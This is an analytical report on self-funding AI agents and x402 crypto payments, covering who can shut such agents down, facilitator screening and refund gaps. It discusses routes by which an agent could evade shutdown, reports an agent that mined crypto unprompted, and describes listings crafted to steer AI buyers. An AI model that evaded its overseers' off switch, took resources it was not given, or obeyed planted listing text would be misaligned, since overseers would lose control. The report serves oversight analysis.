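A person still has to start the program. On the first run, it asks for a name for the agent, starting instructions and its creator's blockchain address. It generates its own Ethereum wallet and signs a message with the wallet's key to get an API key, a password that lets a program use an online service. No step asks for the creator's name or documents.

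The program then runs in a loop. It reads its instructions, its balance and its earlier messages, asks an AI model what to do next, carries out the action and looks at the result. It can run commands on a Linux computer, register web domains and make blockchain payments. A scheduled process checks its balance in the background, and the balance determines how it runs:

- With enough credit, it uses the most capable AI models.
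- When credit is low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks.
- When credit is nearly gone, it cuts its use of the model to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue.
- At zero, it stops.

An automaton buys its computing from Conway Cloud, which rents out servers and sells access to AI models for stablecoins. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, a commentary from the crypto news outlet Bankless, describes this as the new part of the design. Wallets for agents and x402 already existed, but agents could rarely buy the computers they ran on without a person opening an account. Conway Cloud requires neither an account nor an identity check, so an automaton with paying customers could earn and spend without using an on-ramp.

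Conway Research also claims that a successful automaton can pay for further copies of itself, and that three built-in laws keep it honest. The first forbids harming people and takes priority over staying in operation. The software is supposed to prevent an automaton from editing these laws, but the code is open source, so a person can change them before starting it, a weakness shared by all limits in an agent's own program.

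Neither Conway Research nor Bankless gives a figure for what any automaton has earned or spent, and there seem to be no independent accounts. Bankless wrote that whether Conway Cloud works at any meaningful scale was "yet to be verified". Creators' tools include a command for adding funds, with 5.00 as the example amount, so some automatons start on a person's money. If that person bought the funds on an exchange, an on-ramp check applied.

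A researcher could measure some of this by adding up the payments into and out of the automatons' wallets, since each automaton registers its address in a public list on Base. The totals would need careful interpretation, because a payment from a customer and a top-up from the creator's second wallet look the same on the blockchain.

### Who could switch an automaton off

Conway Research is in the strongest position to stop an agent. It owns the servers, and its founder mentions buying more of them. It also supplies the API key and access to the AI models. It could stop the rented machine, cancel the key or decline the payment, even if the agent had plenty of money. Qu and colleagues make the general point that an agent with its own money is still tied to a particular host, so shutting down the host stops it "irrespective of its balance".

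The creator may also be able to stop the program. The instructions let creators run it on their own computer, where they can end it. It is less clear whether they can stop it on a rented server. Conway Research promises creators "full audit rights", which let them inspect the changes the program has made to itself. The published commands show its status, read its logs and add money, but none of them stops it.

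The companies that make the AI models could also cut off Conway Cloud, which lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alongside Kimi, a Chinese model. If the American companies did, every automaton using their models would have to switch. The automatons would lose less by switching if a comparable model with downloadable weights were available, because a host can run such a model on its own machines.

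Circle could freeze the wallet if someone had identified the address and obtained an order. That would stop purchases in USDC, but the agent could still use any credit it had already bought.

An agent that earns its own money still depends on a hosting company with a name and a location. One such company, Conway Research, takes stablecoins from software it hasn't identified, but it presumably has to pay for hardware and electricity, and it likely needs ordinary money for some of that. Its bank or exchange will have identified it. The identity check therefore identifies the host even though it missed the agent, and the police can ask the host to turn off a machine without finding the person who started the program.

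Finding the host may take work, because a blockchain address doesn't show where the software runs. However, an agent that earns money through x402 needs a public web address for customers to reach it, and that address usually leads to a hosting company. An agent that only trades on a blockchain has no such address to trace.

### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Marino and Juels argue that crypto gives agents new ways to cause harm. Their position paper first appeared in July 2025, and they later added cases from 2026. They note that blockchain payments are hard to halt or reverse, addresses don't carry names, and smart contracts pay out without the parties trusting each other. Agents using these systems can make mistakes, follow a bad owner's orders or pursue aims that nobody intended, and can do so at a large scale.

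They describe three dangers:

- **Autonomy.** It may be very hard to stop an agent that uses crypto harmfully, and impossible to undo what it has done.
- **Anonymity.** Investigators may be unable to tie a harmful transaction to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent made it.
- **Automaticity.** A smart contract guarantees payment once its conditions are met, so it can attract suppliers who would never trust a stranger, including people who don't know that they are working for software.

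In one example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract may keep taking victims' money after someone shuts the agent down.

Allen and colleagues seem to take the opposite side. They call it a common misconception that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous, and they distinguish two kinds of autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and execution autonomy if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy. A wallet lets them pay without a person approving each payment, but this is automation, which ordinary financial services can also offer, and it adds to neither kind of autonomy. The agents' operators can still turn off the servers.

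The two papers disagree less than they seem to, and they share an author, Ari Juels. Allen and colleagues are writing about a wallet by itself. Elsewhere in the survey they warn that combining agents, cryptocurrency and decentralised computing could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents". Marino and Juels accept that exchanges, companies that store keys and stablecoin issuers can all intervene, which makes the dangers milder. They also acknowledge the objection that these are old blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator, but reply that agents bring scale, error and unpredictable aims that the older crimes lacked.

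Automaton fits the survey's description. It has a wallet and may have an income, but it runs on servers owned by one company, Conway Research, which can turn it off just as easily however much it earns. It is therefore not "sovereign," as its makers call it, in the sense that matters for control.

The danger that Marino and Juels call anonymity is partly present. The public registry shows that an address belongs to an automaton, which is more than most blockchain addresses reveal, but it doesn't name the creator. Setup asks for the creator's address, which might lead to an exchange and then to a name. The registry lists only programs that register themselves, so it can't show how many agents run without registering.

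Marino and Juels's argument is strongest for harm that outlasts the agent. Turning off a server can prevent further payments, but it can't reverse one already made. They cite an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 in crypto. Even an immediate shutdown would have come too late. The survey's point about servers doesn't address this problem. An identity check doesn't solve it either, although knowing the recipient's name would at least allow someone to ask for the money back.

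I found no report of an automaton using a smart contract to recruit suppliers, so automaticity remains a prediction. Conway Cloud advertises that its customers are AI, so it is not one of the unwitting suppliers that worry Marino and Juels.

An agent is harder to stop when its host is decentralised too. Marino and Juels point to a partnership between ElizaOS, the agent framework, and Oasis, a blockchain network, that lets developers run agents on a network of protected machines with no single operator. Closing one company's servers might not stop an agent there. Each machine still has an owner, but an authority would have to find and persuade many owners instead of one. There is no evidence so far of an agent that both runs on such a network and pays its own costs.

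Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected to Conway's project on different grounds. According to Bankless, he argued that lengthening the time before a person notices and corrects an agent is a step in the wrong direction, and that Ethereum should supply guardrails. His objection applies even when the off switch works, because an operator needs a reason to use it. A company that earns its income from agents has less reason to do so than a bank that has to cover losses from a customer's fraud.

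### Checks that could follow the money

An allow-list would extend the identity check beyond the on-ramp. It is the reverse of Circle's blocklist, because the token's contract rejects any transfer unless an approved company has identified the holder of each wallet. FATF describes a Swiss financial institution that plans to issue a franc stablecoin with an allow-list. Banks and service providers would verify the holders of self-custodied wallets, and only verified wallets could pay each other.

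With such a token, an agent couldn't receive any money, however it earned it, until an identified person was linked to its wallet. The check would still happen once per wallet, but the token's contract would enforce it on every payment. This wouldn't control what the agent bought, and the named person could still give the wallet's key to an unsupervised agent. But investigators would have a name for the seller as well as the buyer.

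The burden would fall on everyone who uses x402 because it needs no account. FATF expects some people to stop using a stablecoin that requires identification, for privacy reasons. Hong Kong's regulator has taken a middle course. It lets applicants for a stablecoin licence start with an allow-list and asks them to plan other safeguards in case they later lift that restriction.

Marino and Juels propose controls on the agent's side, including limits on its funds, a second signature from a person for some payments, and software that looks for signs of agents in blockchain transactions. They also want developers to test, before release, whether an agent can learn to use crypto that nobody gave it. Those tests would have to cover agents without a wallet, since the Alibaba agent began mining without being told to.

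An allow-list covers only the tokens that use it, and an x402 seller chooses which tokens it accepts. If USDC required identification and another dollar token didn't, a self-funding agent could ask to be paid in the other one. The check would then affect the agent only if its customers refused to pay in that token or its hosting company refused to accept it.

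## Can the companies that process x402 payments refuse an agent?

An agent with its own income still needs someone to submit its payments to a blockchain. In x402, a facilitator normally does this, and three facilitators handle most of the traffic. Any of them can refuse a payment, but a refusal seldom stops the agent from paying, because the facilitator never holds the money and the seller can use another one.

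### Who carries the traffic

Wang and colleagues studied 119 million transactions, about 91.5 million on Base and 28.2 million on Solana. Few took place before October 2025. Traffic then peaked before the end of that year at about 3.5 million transactions a day, worth over $2.7 million.

Coinbase was by far the largest facilitator, with 77.17 million payments worth $26.85 million, or about 35 cents each. Those figures match a table from the public tracker x402scan, in which 15 major facilitators handled about 157 million payments. Coinbase has 49% of the payments in that table and 65% of the money. PayAI and Dexter come next, and the three together have 86% of the payments. Dividing Coinbase's 77 million payments by the 119 million would exaggerate its share, because the table's total is larger.

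About 93% of the 53,576 sellers in the study used only one facilitator. They didn't all use the same one, so the figure doesn't measure how many depend on Coinbase. The study counted each blockchain address as a seller, and one business may have several addresses.

By mid-May 2026 Coinbase's lead looked much smaller, though the figures aren't directly comparable. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a dashboard on Dune, a blockchain data service, that put Coinbase at 32.7%, Dexter at 24.7% and PayAI at 13.5%, or 71% between them. The x402scan table counts payments since launch, while the Dune figures have no stated time period and may be shares of payments or of dollars. The Dune figures also seem to include Polygon, another blockchain, which had 10% of the traffic.

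A third count makes it less likely that Coinbase's share has actually collapsed. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured payments on Base and Solana from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Coinbase settled 63.5% of the payments on Base, and Dexter settled 67.7% of those on Solana. The study reports the two chains separately because Solana needs a looser counting rule, but adding their payments together gives Coinbase about 47%, close to the x402scan figure. The Dune shares may cover a short recent period, in which case Coinbase is losing share, or they may measure something else.

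### How much of the traffic is genuine

Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, has newer totals. It had counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base by October 2026, according to Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports over 165 million payments across all chains, worth more than $50 million, and puts 87% of payments at ten cents or less. But payments above $1 made up 95% of the value on Base, according to TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026). A control that applied only to payments above $1 would therefore cover nearly all the money but miss most of the purchases.

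Counts limited to Base and Solana also leave out newer traffic. The XRP Ledger, a separate blockchain, carried 8 million x402 payments in one month, according to *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, October 2026). Base averaged about 4.4 million per 30 days in the first half of 2026.

But a payment count is a poor guide to what agents do, because an operator can pay itself for almost nothing. The facilitator covers the network fee and the money comes straight back. Ling and colleagues traced the money behind 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, and sorted the payments into three groups:

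- **Fictitious:** 21.2% of payments and 54% of the money. The payer and the recipient had the same address, or the money never left a closed group of wallets.
- **Internal:** 63.8% of payments and 17% of the money. The payer and the recipient belonged to one group of linked wallets, but the group wasn't fully closed.
- **Unattributed:** 15.0% of payments and 29% of the money. The recipient was outside any group that the researchers could connect to the payer.

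In one internal group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of what it received back to the wallet that had funded the group. This looks artificial, but the researchers make no claim about intent. A company that holds money for many customers could produce a similar pattern on top of real sales, so the researchers give only a range for genuine commerce, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that sellers in Coinbase's public catalogue received from payers with no visible link to them.

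Other researchers used different filters. Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), written for TRM Labs, removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left about half of the money. Hodge then applied a loose and a strict test of whether a payer behaved like an agent. The strict test may miss some agents because it treats an agent that always pays the same price as an ordinary script. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, written with the data firm Artemis, removed test payments and wash trading (payments between related wallets that inflate a count). Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, written for the investment firm a16z crypto, made a similar adjustment to payments from a single 30-day period.

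| Estimate | Before filtering | After filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ling and colleagues, Base only, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million |
| Hodge, Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million, of which $0.15 million to $1.9 million looks like agents |
| Visa, May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Not given, but higher | $15.0 million |
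| Levine, 30 days | $24 million reported, $3 million found on the blockchain | $1.6 million |

The artificial traffic also suggests that facilitators do not readily refuse payments. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in roughly two weeks, and facilitators submitted the payments. Comparing the sender's address with the recipient's would have caught every one.

Fees may have reduced traffic more than refusals did. Coinbase began charging sellers for each settlement on 1 January 2026, and Base then had its largest lasting fall in traffic, about 684,000 payments a day. Some large operators were winding down at about the same time, so Ling and colleagues can't say how much of the fall the fee caused.

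The market shares have the same weakness as the totals. If most payments are circular, Coinbase's 63.5% share on Base mainly reflects circular payments. Its share of purchases by genuine agents could be much higher or lower.

### What a facilitator can refuse

A facilitator can decline a payment for any reason it finds in the two addresses, the amount or the web address of the item.

Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* describes two kinds of check for "sanctioned or high-risk addresses". One compares addresses with OFAC's sanctions lists, and the other, called Know Your Transaction, looks for risk in an address's payment history. Coinbase says it screens every transaction. The page doesn't explain what makes an address high-risk or report how many payments Coinbase has declined, so outsiders can't judge how strict the screening is. The x402 specification doesn't require facilitators such as PayAI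 and Dexter to run similar checks.

Checking every payment is better than checking a customer once, because a wallet that passes the first check can come under sanctions afterward. OFAC can list a single wallet or a whole company, according to *Agentic payments compliance* by Range, which sells screening tools. When OFAC lists a company, every wallet the company owns is off-limits, including those that investigators link to it months later.

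However, sanctions screening covers a narrow set of harms. An agent that sends spam from a new address would normally pass. A card issuer might notice that a customer's spending had changed, but the standard design doesn't have a facilitator track spending over time. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* treats the facilitator as "stateless", which means it checks each payment against the current balance and isn't expected to keep track of the buyer's other requests. A company could add that tracking, and one with 87 million payments on record would have plenty of data.

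Facilitators also can't reliably refuse payments by type of purchase. The agent's signature doesn't cover the item's web address, so the seller's software has to check that the payment matches the request. Some official x402 software didn't do this properly, so an agent could receive a different item from the one the facilitator saw, provided the price was the same.

Coinbase has more power over sellers than over agents. An agent needs no account with Coinbase, but a seller must connect with a Coinbase key, so Coinbase can cut the seller off. It can also leave a seller out of its catalogue, where agents look for services. That would do limited harm, since less than 2% of the $12.8 million that Ling and colleagues couldn't attribute to linked wallets went to sellers in the catalogue.

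### Why a refused buyer can still pay

The facilitator never holds the money, so the agent still has its USDC after a refusal. A freeze, by contrast, stops the agent from spending USDC anywhere on that blockchain. The seller can also send the same purchase through another facilitator. Ling and colleagues list 30 facilitators on Base and 15 on Solana, some of which operate on both.

According to x402's documentation, a seller can also check and settle payments itself. Fireblocks offers open-source software for this, along with a hosted version (*x402 facilitator overview*). A seller that runs a facilitator on its own server needs no one else's approval and chooses what screening it does.

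Most sellers probably won't set up a second facilitator for the sake of one customer. Suppose a data company makes 100,000 one-cent sales a month through Coinbase, and Coinbase refuses 1% of them. The company loses $10 of its $1,000 a month, which wouldn't pay for an hour of a programmer's time. The refused agent then has to find another seller, so Coinbase's refusals have some practical force, especially since so few sellers have a second facilitator ready.

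But a seller has a strong reason to use a different facilitator from the start if most of its business comes from buyers Coinbase would refuse. Screening therefore works best with sellers who have little interest in serving the buyers it blocks.

Coinbase's traffic is also concentrated where its refusals have the least effect. It settled 63.5% of payments on Base, where a seller can submit a signed payment another way, but only 1.7% on Solana, where the agent would have to sign again. Dexter's policy matters far more on Solana.

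### Fifteen facilitators and eight rules

A facilitator trusted to refuse agents should at least process ordinary payments correctly. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which carried 99% of the transactions in their measurement period, against eight security rules based on how x402 works. Under the first four, the payment must match the seller's terms, carry the payer's real authorisation and be within its validity period, and the facilitator must report success only after settlement. The other four protect the facilitator's own money. It should refuse payments that are pointless or bound to fail, cap the fees it covers, check each payment again just before submitting it, and carry out nothing beyond the expected transfer.

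The researchers acted as both buyer and seller, using their own wallets. They sent each facilitator payments with deliberate faults, such as the wrong amount or an expired date, and compared its responses with what happened on the blockchain. They used test networks where they could and limited their requests to avoid disrupting the services.

All 15 facilitators broke at least one rule, and every rule was broken by at least one of them. The tests found 49 violations, which the researchers traced to 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Most violations involved the facilitator's own costs. Of the 15 facilitators, 14 accepted payments they should have rejected as pointless or likely to fail, and 14 didn't do a proper second check. Fewer facilitators mishandled the payment itself, but those failures were serious. One approved a payment from a wallet that didn't have the money, and another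 could be led to accept a payment that the buyer had already used.

None of the rules covers sanctions screening, so the results don't show that any facilitator let a sanctioned buyer through. They still matter for control, because the blockchain has no record of a purchase if the seller delivers the item but the payment never settles. An investigator who relies on the blockchain will therefore undercount what the agent obtained. The researchers also rated all 15 facilitators at high risk of attacks that drain their fee money or disrupt their service. Because so few sellers keep a second facilitator, such an attack could stop thousands of harmless agents from buying anything.

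Wang and colleagues suggest that sellers guard against a dishonest or failing facilitator by arranging a fallback or running their own. This also weakens a facilitator's power to refuse an agent, because a seller with either option can ignore the refusal.

Some of the faults are probably gone. The researchers reported them to 14 of the 15 operators in January 2026. By 6 February, Coinbase, PayAI and the smaller facilitator Mogami had together confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them.

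### Web gateways

Many websites sit behind a gateway, a company's network that receives each request before the seller's server does. Cloudflare runs one, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs another called CloudFront. Visa credits Cloudflare and Coinbase with starting x402, and AWS has published a guide to charging for web applications through x402 on CloudFront.

A gateway can turn an agent away before showing it a price. It can act on the agent's network address, its rate of requests or the way its software identifies itself, without recognising its wallet. It can also block an agent that isn't paying, such as one probing a site for weaknesses. No facilitator is involved yet, so having a backup doesn't help.

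The gateway may also detect a pattern that no single seller can. If an agent sends one request to each of 500 sites, it looks harmless to each of them, but a company that protects all 500 sees 500 requests from one place. A card network has a similar view across many shops, though the gateway sees web traffic and not necessarily the buyer's wallet.

The limits on refusing an agent are mostly commercial. The gateway works for the seller, who generally wants paying customers, so its defaults are likely to favour letting agents in. It's also hard to tell a harmful agent from a useful one when both run on the same cloud provider's computers and send similar requests. An agent refused at one gateway can still buy from a seller that uses another gateway or none.

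### Sellers that ask who is buying

A seller can refuse an agent more firmly than anyone else, because it can withhold its goods. It might accept only agents on a public register, or only those with proof that a person is behind them. An ordinary x402 payment includes neither a register check nor such proof.

The best-known register uses a standard called ERC-8004, which lets anyone record an agent's identity on a blockchain. ASPERN's data dashboard, *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, found about 1.68 million registrations by late 2026, of which only 12% carried a readable description of the agent. Few of the registered agents seem to be buying, since ASPERN could match just 584 of 39,843 paying addresses to an agent it could name. A seller that accepted only those agents would accept about 15 of every 1,000 paying addresses.

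Registration doesn't prove much either. Hodge points out that claiming to own an agent's address is voluntary, that nobody verifies the claim, and that most participants don't make one. Reputation scores have similar problems. In ASPERN's data, ten addresses wrote 38% of the ratings, and nearly nine in ten rated agents had only one rater.

Proof that a human set up an agent would be harder to fake if a trusted company had checked the person, and it could let a seller ban an owner along with all of that owner's agents. But the proof would only identify who set the agent up, not predict what the agent will do, and it would bring back the sign-up step that x402 was designed to remove. A seller of one-cent weather readings gains little from asking for it, but a seller of bulk email or access to other people's computers has more reason to ask, because a complaint could cost it far more than a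 cent.

Refusal by individual sellers might still work better than the register suggests, because a small number of buyers make most of the payments. ASPERN attributes 87% of the agent payments it analyzes to 446 addresses, few enough for a group of large sellers to review by hand. But much of the traffic may be operators paying themselves, and a small harmful agent would be among the other 39,000 or so addresses.

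### Operators that batch tiny payments

Some services put only the totals of many small payments on the blockchain, as x402's "batch-settlement" scheme does. The buyer makes a deposit and signs a voucher against it for each purchase. Coinbase's facilitator, which still lists the scheme, checks vouchers without a blockchain transaction. One later transaction can claim thousands of them.

Batching changes when a facilitator can refuse a payment. If an agent buys 5,000 items at one cent each, ordinary x402 creates 5,000 transfers, and a facilitator can screen every one. With batching, one deposit and one claim might cover the whole $50. Coinbase's charge would fall from $5 to $0.002, not counting free transactions. The public record would show that $50 had moved, but not the number or timing of the purchases. Coinbase doesn't say on its page whether it screens addresses at each voucher or only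 when money moves on the blockchain.

Sessions in Stripe and Tempo's rival protocol also do not need a separate blockchain transaction for each request, according to Dune. Visa reports that the protocol settled about $25,000 over roughly 115,000 payments in its first few weeks, starting in mid-March 2026.

Whoever keeps the tally of purchases sees each one and can stop accepting new ones at any moment. If it also holds the customers' money, it can, like a bank, refuse all of a customer's spending with any seller. If the deposit sits in a smart contract, the operator can stop serving the agent, but the contract's rules determine who gets the money back.

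Such operators could become more important than facilitators. Hodge found that one payment contract took most of the identifiable x402 commerce on Base in the first half of 2026, and that AI services later returned through a router, which passes payments from many agents to many sellers. If an agent makes all its purchases through one router, the router's operator can cut off all of them with one decision. The agent can avoid this by paying sellers directly, but each purchase then costs more.

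### The companies that run the blockchains

Coinbase controls Base's only sequencer, the system that puts transactions in order. In principle, Coinbase could leave out an agent's transactions no matter which facilitator submitted them. This would be far harder to avoid than a refusal by Coinbase's own facilitator.

Coinbase's documentation describes screening at the facilitator but not at the sequencer. Screening at the sequencer would also be imprecise, because the sequencer receives blockchain addresses and amounts but no web address, and it handles every other kind of transaction on Base. Excluding people when the law doesn't require it could also drive other users away.

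On Solana, many independent computers called validators take turns adding transactions. A validator that refused an agent's payment would probably only delay it until another validator's turn. Nearly all of them would have to agree to refuse the payment to stop it for good.

An agent blocked on Base could pay on another blockchain if the seller accepts payment there. About 42% of the listings in Coinbase's catalogue accept Solana, according to Ling and colleagues, and almost all of those also accept Base. The agent couldn't pay most of the rest. The catalogue contains many duplicates, so the share of actual sellers that accept both could be quite different.

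### Who has to screen

US sanctions rules bind every American person and company, whatever their part in a payment. The rules forbid dealing with anyone on OFAC's lists but don't prescribe a method of checking, and a company that doesn't screen can be liable for a payment involving a listed party it failed to recognise. Coinbase, Cloudflare, Amazon and an American seller of weather data all have a legal reason to avoid listed buyers. A facilitator run from abroad may have no such reason unless its own country has similar rules or it has enough connection to the United States.

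US rules probably reach a large part of this market. According to FintecDaily, the use of AI models is the largest category of x402 purchases, and Chainalysis attributed 88% of payments in that category to American wallets.

The broader duties to identify customers and report suspicious payments apply only to the companies that FATF calls service providers. The table applies FATF's definition to each party, but most of the answers are inferences because the definition is older than these services.

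| Party | Duty to identify customers and report suspicious payments | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitator | Unsettled | It never holds the money and can't redirect it, but it submits transfers for others and may charge for doing so |
| Web gateway | Probably none | It handles web requests and not the money |
| Seller | Generally none | It receives payment for its own goods |
| Batching operator that holds customers' balances | Probably yes | It stores and transfers crypto for other people |
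| Batching operator whose customers' deposits sit in a smart contract | Unsettled | It controls the tally but may not control the money |
| Blockchain operator | Probably none | It orders transactions without taking charge of anyone's tokens |

Regulators could settle whether a facilitator that submits a signed payment is transferring crypto for someone else. If it is, facilitators would have to verify their customers' identities. The seller would be easier to identify than the buyer, since it already has an account with a company like Coinbase. Identifying the buyer would require the sign-up that x402 leaves out, and some sellers would probably respond by running their own facilitators.

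A duty to report would also need new definitions of suspicious activity. Hodge notes that agents' payments fall below almost every threshold for value and above almost every threshold for number. A rule that flags transfers over $1,000 would miss an agent spending a cent at a time, and one that flags a hundred payments a day would flag many ordinary agents.

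## What corrects a wrong payment when there is no chargeback?

Spending limits, screening and refusals work before the money moves. Once an ordinary x402 payment has settled, usually only the seller can correct a mistake. Coinbase tells sellers to issue refunds by sending a new transfer to the payer's address, and says that payment finality "puts the burden on buyers to choose who they pay". The rival Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) also has no refund procedure of its own, according to MPP's *Refunds*.

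### What a chargeback does besides returning the money

Suppose a shop owner pays a data company $20 by card through Stripe, receives an empty file and wins a chargeback. The data company loses the $20 and pays Stripe's $15 dispute fee, so it loses money on every customer who wins a chargeback.

Complaints also help identify bad sellers. One shop owner can't tell whether the empty file was an accident, but Visa and the seller's bank receive complaints from unrelated customers. A buyer who only wants $20 back therefore helps trigger the monitoring that protects later customers.

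Dishonest customers abuse the system by keeping the goods and disputing the payment anyway, which final settlement prevents.

x402 gives buyers nowhere to file a complaint. Coinbase's catalogue includes services that have settled a payment, but Coinbase makes no claim about whether they work. A service drops in the rankings when it loses traffic, so a seller of worthless data can keep its place as long as new agents keep arriving.

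### Buyers who pay and receive nothing

In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) tested where x402 sales can fail. They ran more than 25,000 payment requests on private blockchains and on Base's test network, where tokens have no value. They also tried four live services on test networks and read the code of three software kits.

In one test, the buyer paid 0.0001 test USDC and got nothing. On Base, anyone holding a signed x402 message can submit it. If someone other than the facilitator does so first, the money still reaches the seller, but the facilitator's attempt fails because the contract accepts each message only once. The seller's server then treats the request as unpaid and refuses to deliver. The researchers wanted to show that this could happen, so they don't estimate how often it does.

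The seller in this case may be honest and not know it has the money. It would find out only by comparing incoming transfers with its delivery records. A card customer could tell the card issuer that nothing had arrived.

A buyer can also pay the wrong seller. Li and colleagues built a copy of a service catalogue and asked three AI models to choose from it, with 15 queries in each of 12 categories. When they added one listing with text written to appeal to a model, the models chose it 69% to 72% of the time. In a separate test, they added ordinary-looking listings from one imaginary seller using several names. The models chose that seller 27.5% of the time when it had one listing and 60.2% when it had five.

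Five fake listings won 93% of choices in document generation but only about 16% in crypto data, because the models had many more services to choose from there. Newer models or a better search tool might also lower these shares. Still, the test shows a weakness in relying on buyers to choose carefully, since the seller writes much of what the agent reads before choosing.

### Sellers who deliver and don't get paid

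In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling and colleagues looked mostly at the seller's side. They listed five rules that a sound x402 sale should follow, such as one delivery per payment. Using only their own accounts, they then tested Coinbase's official software and a system that sells AI output, made by the crypto software company Thirdweb. They traced each failure to the protocol, the software or the operator's settings.

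Because the buyer's signature doesn't cover the item for sale, a payment for one item bought another at the same price in all 100 trials. The seller still receives the right amount, but a buyer could use the flaw to get something that was sold out or restricted. Of the 868 web hosts in Coinbase's catalogue in June 2026, 331 (38%) sold several items at the same price.

One payment can also produce several deliveries. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers sent 20 copies of a payment at once through Coinbase's facilitator, and in three rounds the seller delivered twice. On a test network, Li and colleagues found that another service answered 248 requests for one payment of a tenth of a cent. In each case, the blockchain recorded a single normal payment.

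In the "upto" scheme, the check before the work doesn't set any money aside, so several requests can rely on the same money. On Thirdweb's system, 50 simultaneous requests relied on an allowance of one cent. The system answered all 50 but could collect for only four, so about 98% of the work by value went unpaid.

The operator's settings caused a similar loss. The facilitator checked payments faster than it settled them, and the seller delivered without waiting for settlement. In a burst of 50 requests, all the buyers got their answers but only five paid.

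### Why the bill for AI work is hard to check

Many AI models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The company selling access pays for this text, but the buyer sees only the answer. Two answers of the same length can therefore cost the seller very different amounts.

Suppose a short answer costs the seller one cent when the question is easy and nine cents when it needs a lot of hidden work. If the seller charges by the length of the visible answer, the price is the same for both questions. At one cent, the seller loses eight cents on each hard question. At nine cents, the buyer with an easy question pays nine times the cost. A price of three cents is off by the same factor in both cases, at three times the cost of the easy question and a third of the cost of the hard one.

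Ling and colleagues proved that no such price can do better. If P is the price, and C_min and C_max are the lowest and highest costs behind the same visible answer, then:

(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min

The first ratio is the overcharge on easy questions and the second is the shortfall on hard ones. The price cancels out when the two are multiplied, so lowering one raises the other. The larger of the two is always at least the square root of C_max / C_min, which is three in the example.

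A hostile buyer could push a seller's costs to an estimated 35 to 3,213 times the price, depending on the AI model. These figures are rough because they rest partly on estimates of hidden text from other research. Ordinary use causes the problem too, since 15% to 25% of the real prompts examined produced more than five times the usual hidden text.

A seller could avoid the dilemma by charging for the hidden work as well, but the buyer would then have to trust the seller's count, and no outsider could easily settle a dispute over the bill.

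### Which faults have fixes

Some of these faults come from the protocol, so they affect every seller who follows it. Others depend on how a company wrote or configured its software.

| Fault | Who loses | Where it lies | State of the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone else submits the payment first | Buyer | Protocol, for fixed-price payments | The "upto" contract already checks who submits; Li and colleagues propose the same for fixed prices |
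| One payment buys a different item | Seller | Protocol, and software that doesn't check | Needs the buyer's signature to cover the item |
| One payment brings several deliveries | Seller | Software | Fixed in part for Solana in March 2026; an optional safeguard exists elsewhere |
| Requests overdraw an "upto" allowance | Seller | Protocol | Proposed: lock the money before starting work |
| Seller delivers faster than it can collect | Seller | Operator's settings | Collect before delivering |
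| Hidden computation | Either | Seller's pricing | No complete fix while price depends on the visible answer |
| Manipulated listings | Buyer | Catalogue, before payment starts | Proposed: check listings and limit duplicates |

With the Solana fix, the software keeps a record of recent payments for 120 seconds. An optional payment identifier also lets a seller recognise a repeated request. Coinbase's facilitator supports the identifier, but each seller has to turn it on.

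The software faults look fixable. Ling and colleagues built a facilitator with added defences that blocked all 500 test attacks and added 28 milliseconds to a typical request. Separate tests of 15 facilitators led to several repairs. Flaws reported to Coinbase in November 2025 may since have been repaired without an announcement.

Repairing the software would prevent many failed sales, but it wouldn't help a buyer who receives a false weather reading from a seller whose software works.

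### Holding the money until delivery

x402 gained an escrow option on 13 May 2026, when its maintainers accepted *Add authCapture scheme specification*, a proposal by A1igator (2026), a developer at the refund project x402r. The buyer authorises a payment, and a smart contract holds the money and releases it to the seller after delivery. If nobody has claimed the money by a deadline, the buyer can take it back without anyone's approval.

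The weak point is the decision to release the money. x402's *Scheme*, the specification for this option, gives one party, which can be the facilitator or another smart contract, the power to release or refund it. The buyer can recover unclaimed money, but if that party pays a seller who never delivered, the buyer needs its help to get a refund. x402r adds a period for requesting refunds and an arbiter to decide contested ones.

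Delivery is hard to prove. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) propose an escrow for purchases such as flights and repairs, and rank the kinds of evidence that could release the money. These include a seller's own statement, a signed copy of an order record and a ruling by an arbiter. Even the signed record proves only that someone reported a delivery. The design comes from a company that would run the service, and its designers haven't yet measured its performance.

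Holding one cent in escrow and then releasing it takes two blockchain transactions. Wang and colleagues found an average fee of 0.17 cents per transaction, so the two would cost 0.34 cents, about a third of the price. Escrow transactions probably cost more than average.

Coinbase's buyer software supports the escrow option by default, and Coinbase uses it for business checkouts, where a seller can refund all or part of a payment. Coinbase says in its documentation that refunds "work exactly like card payments", which is fair from the seller's side, but the buyer has no card issuer to appeal to. Few sellers in Coinbase's catalogue had adopted escrow by June 2026. Ling and colleagues found that 99.6% of 915 offered only fixed-price payment. The escrow option was less than a month old then, so use may have grown.

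### Contracts with an arbiter

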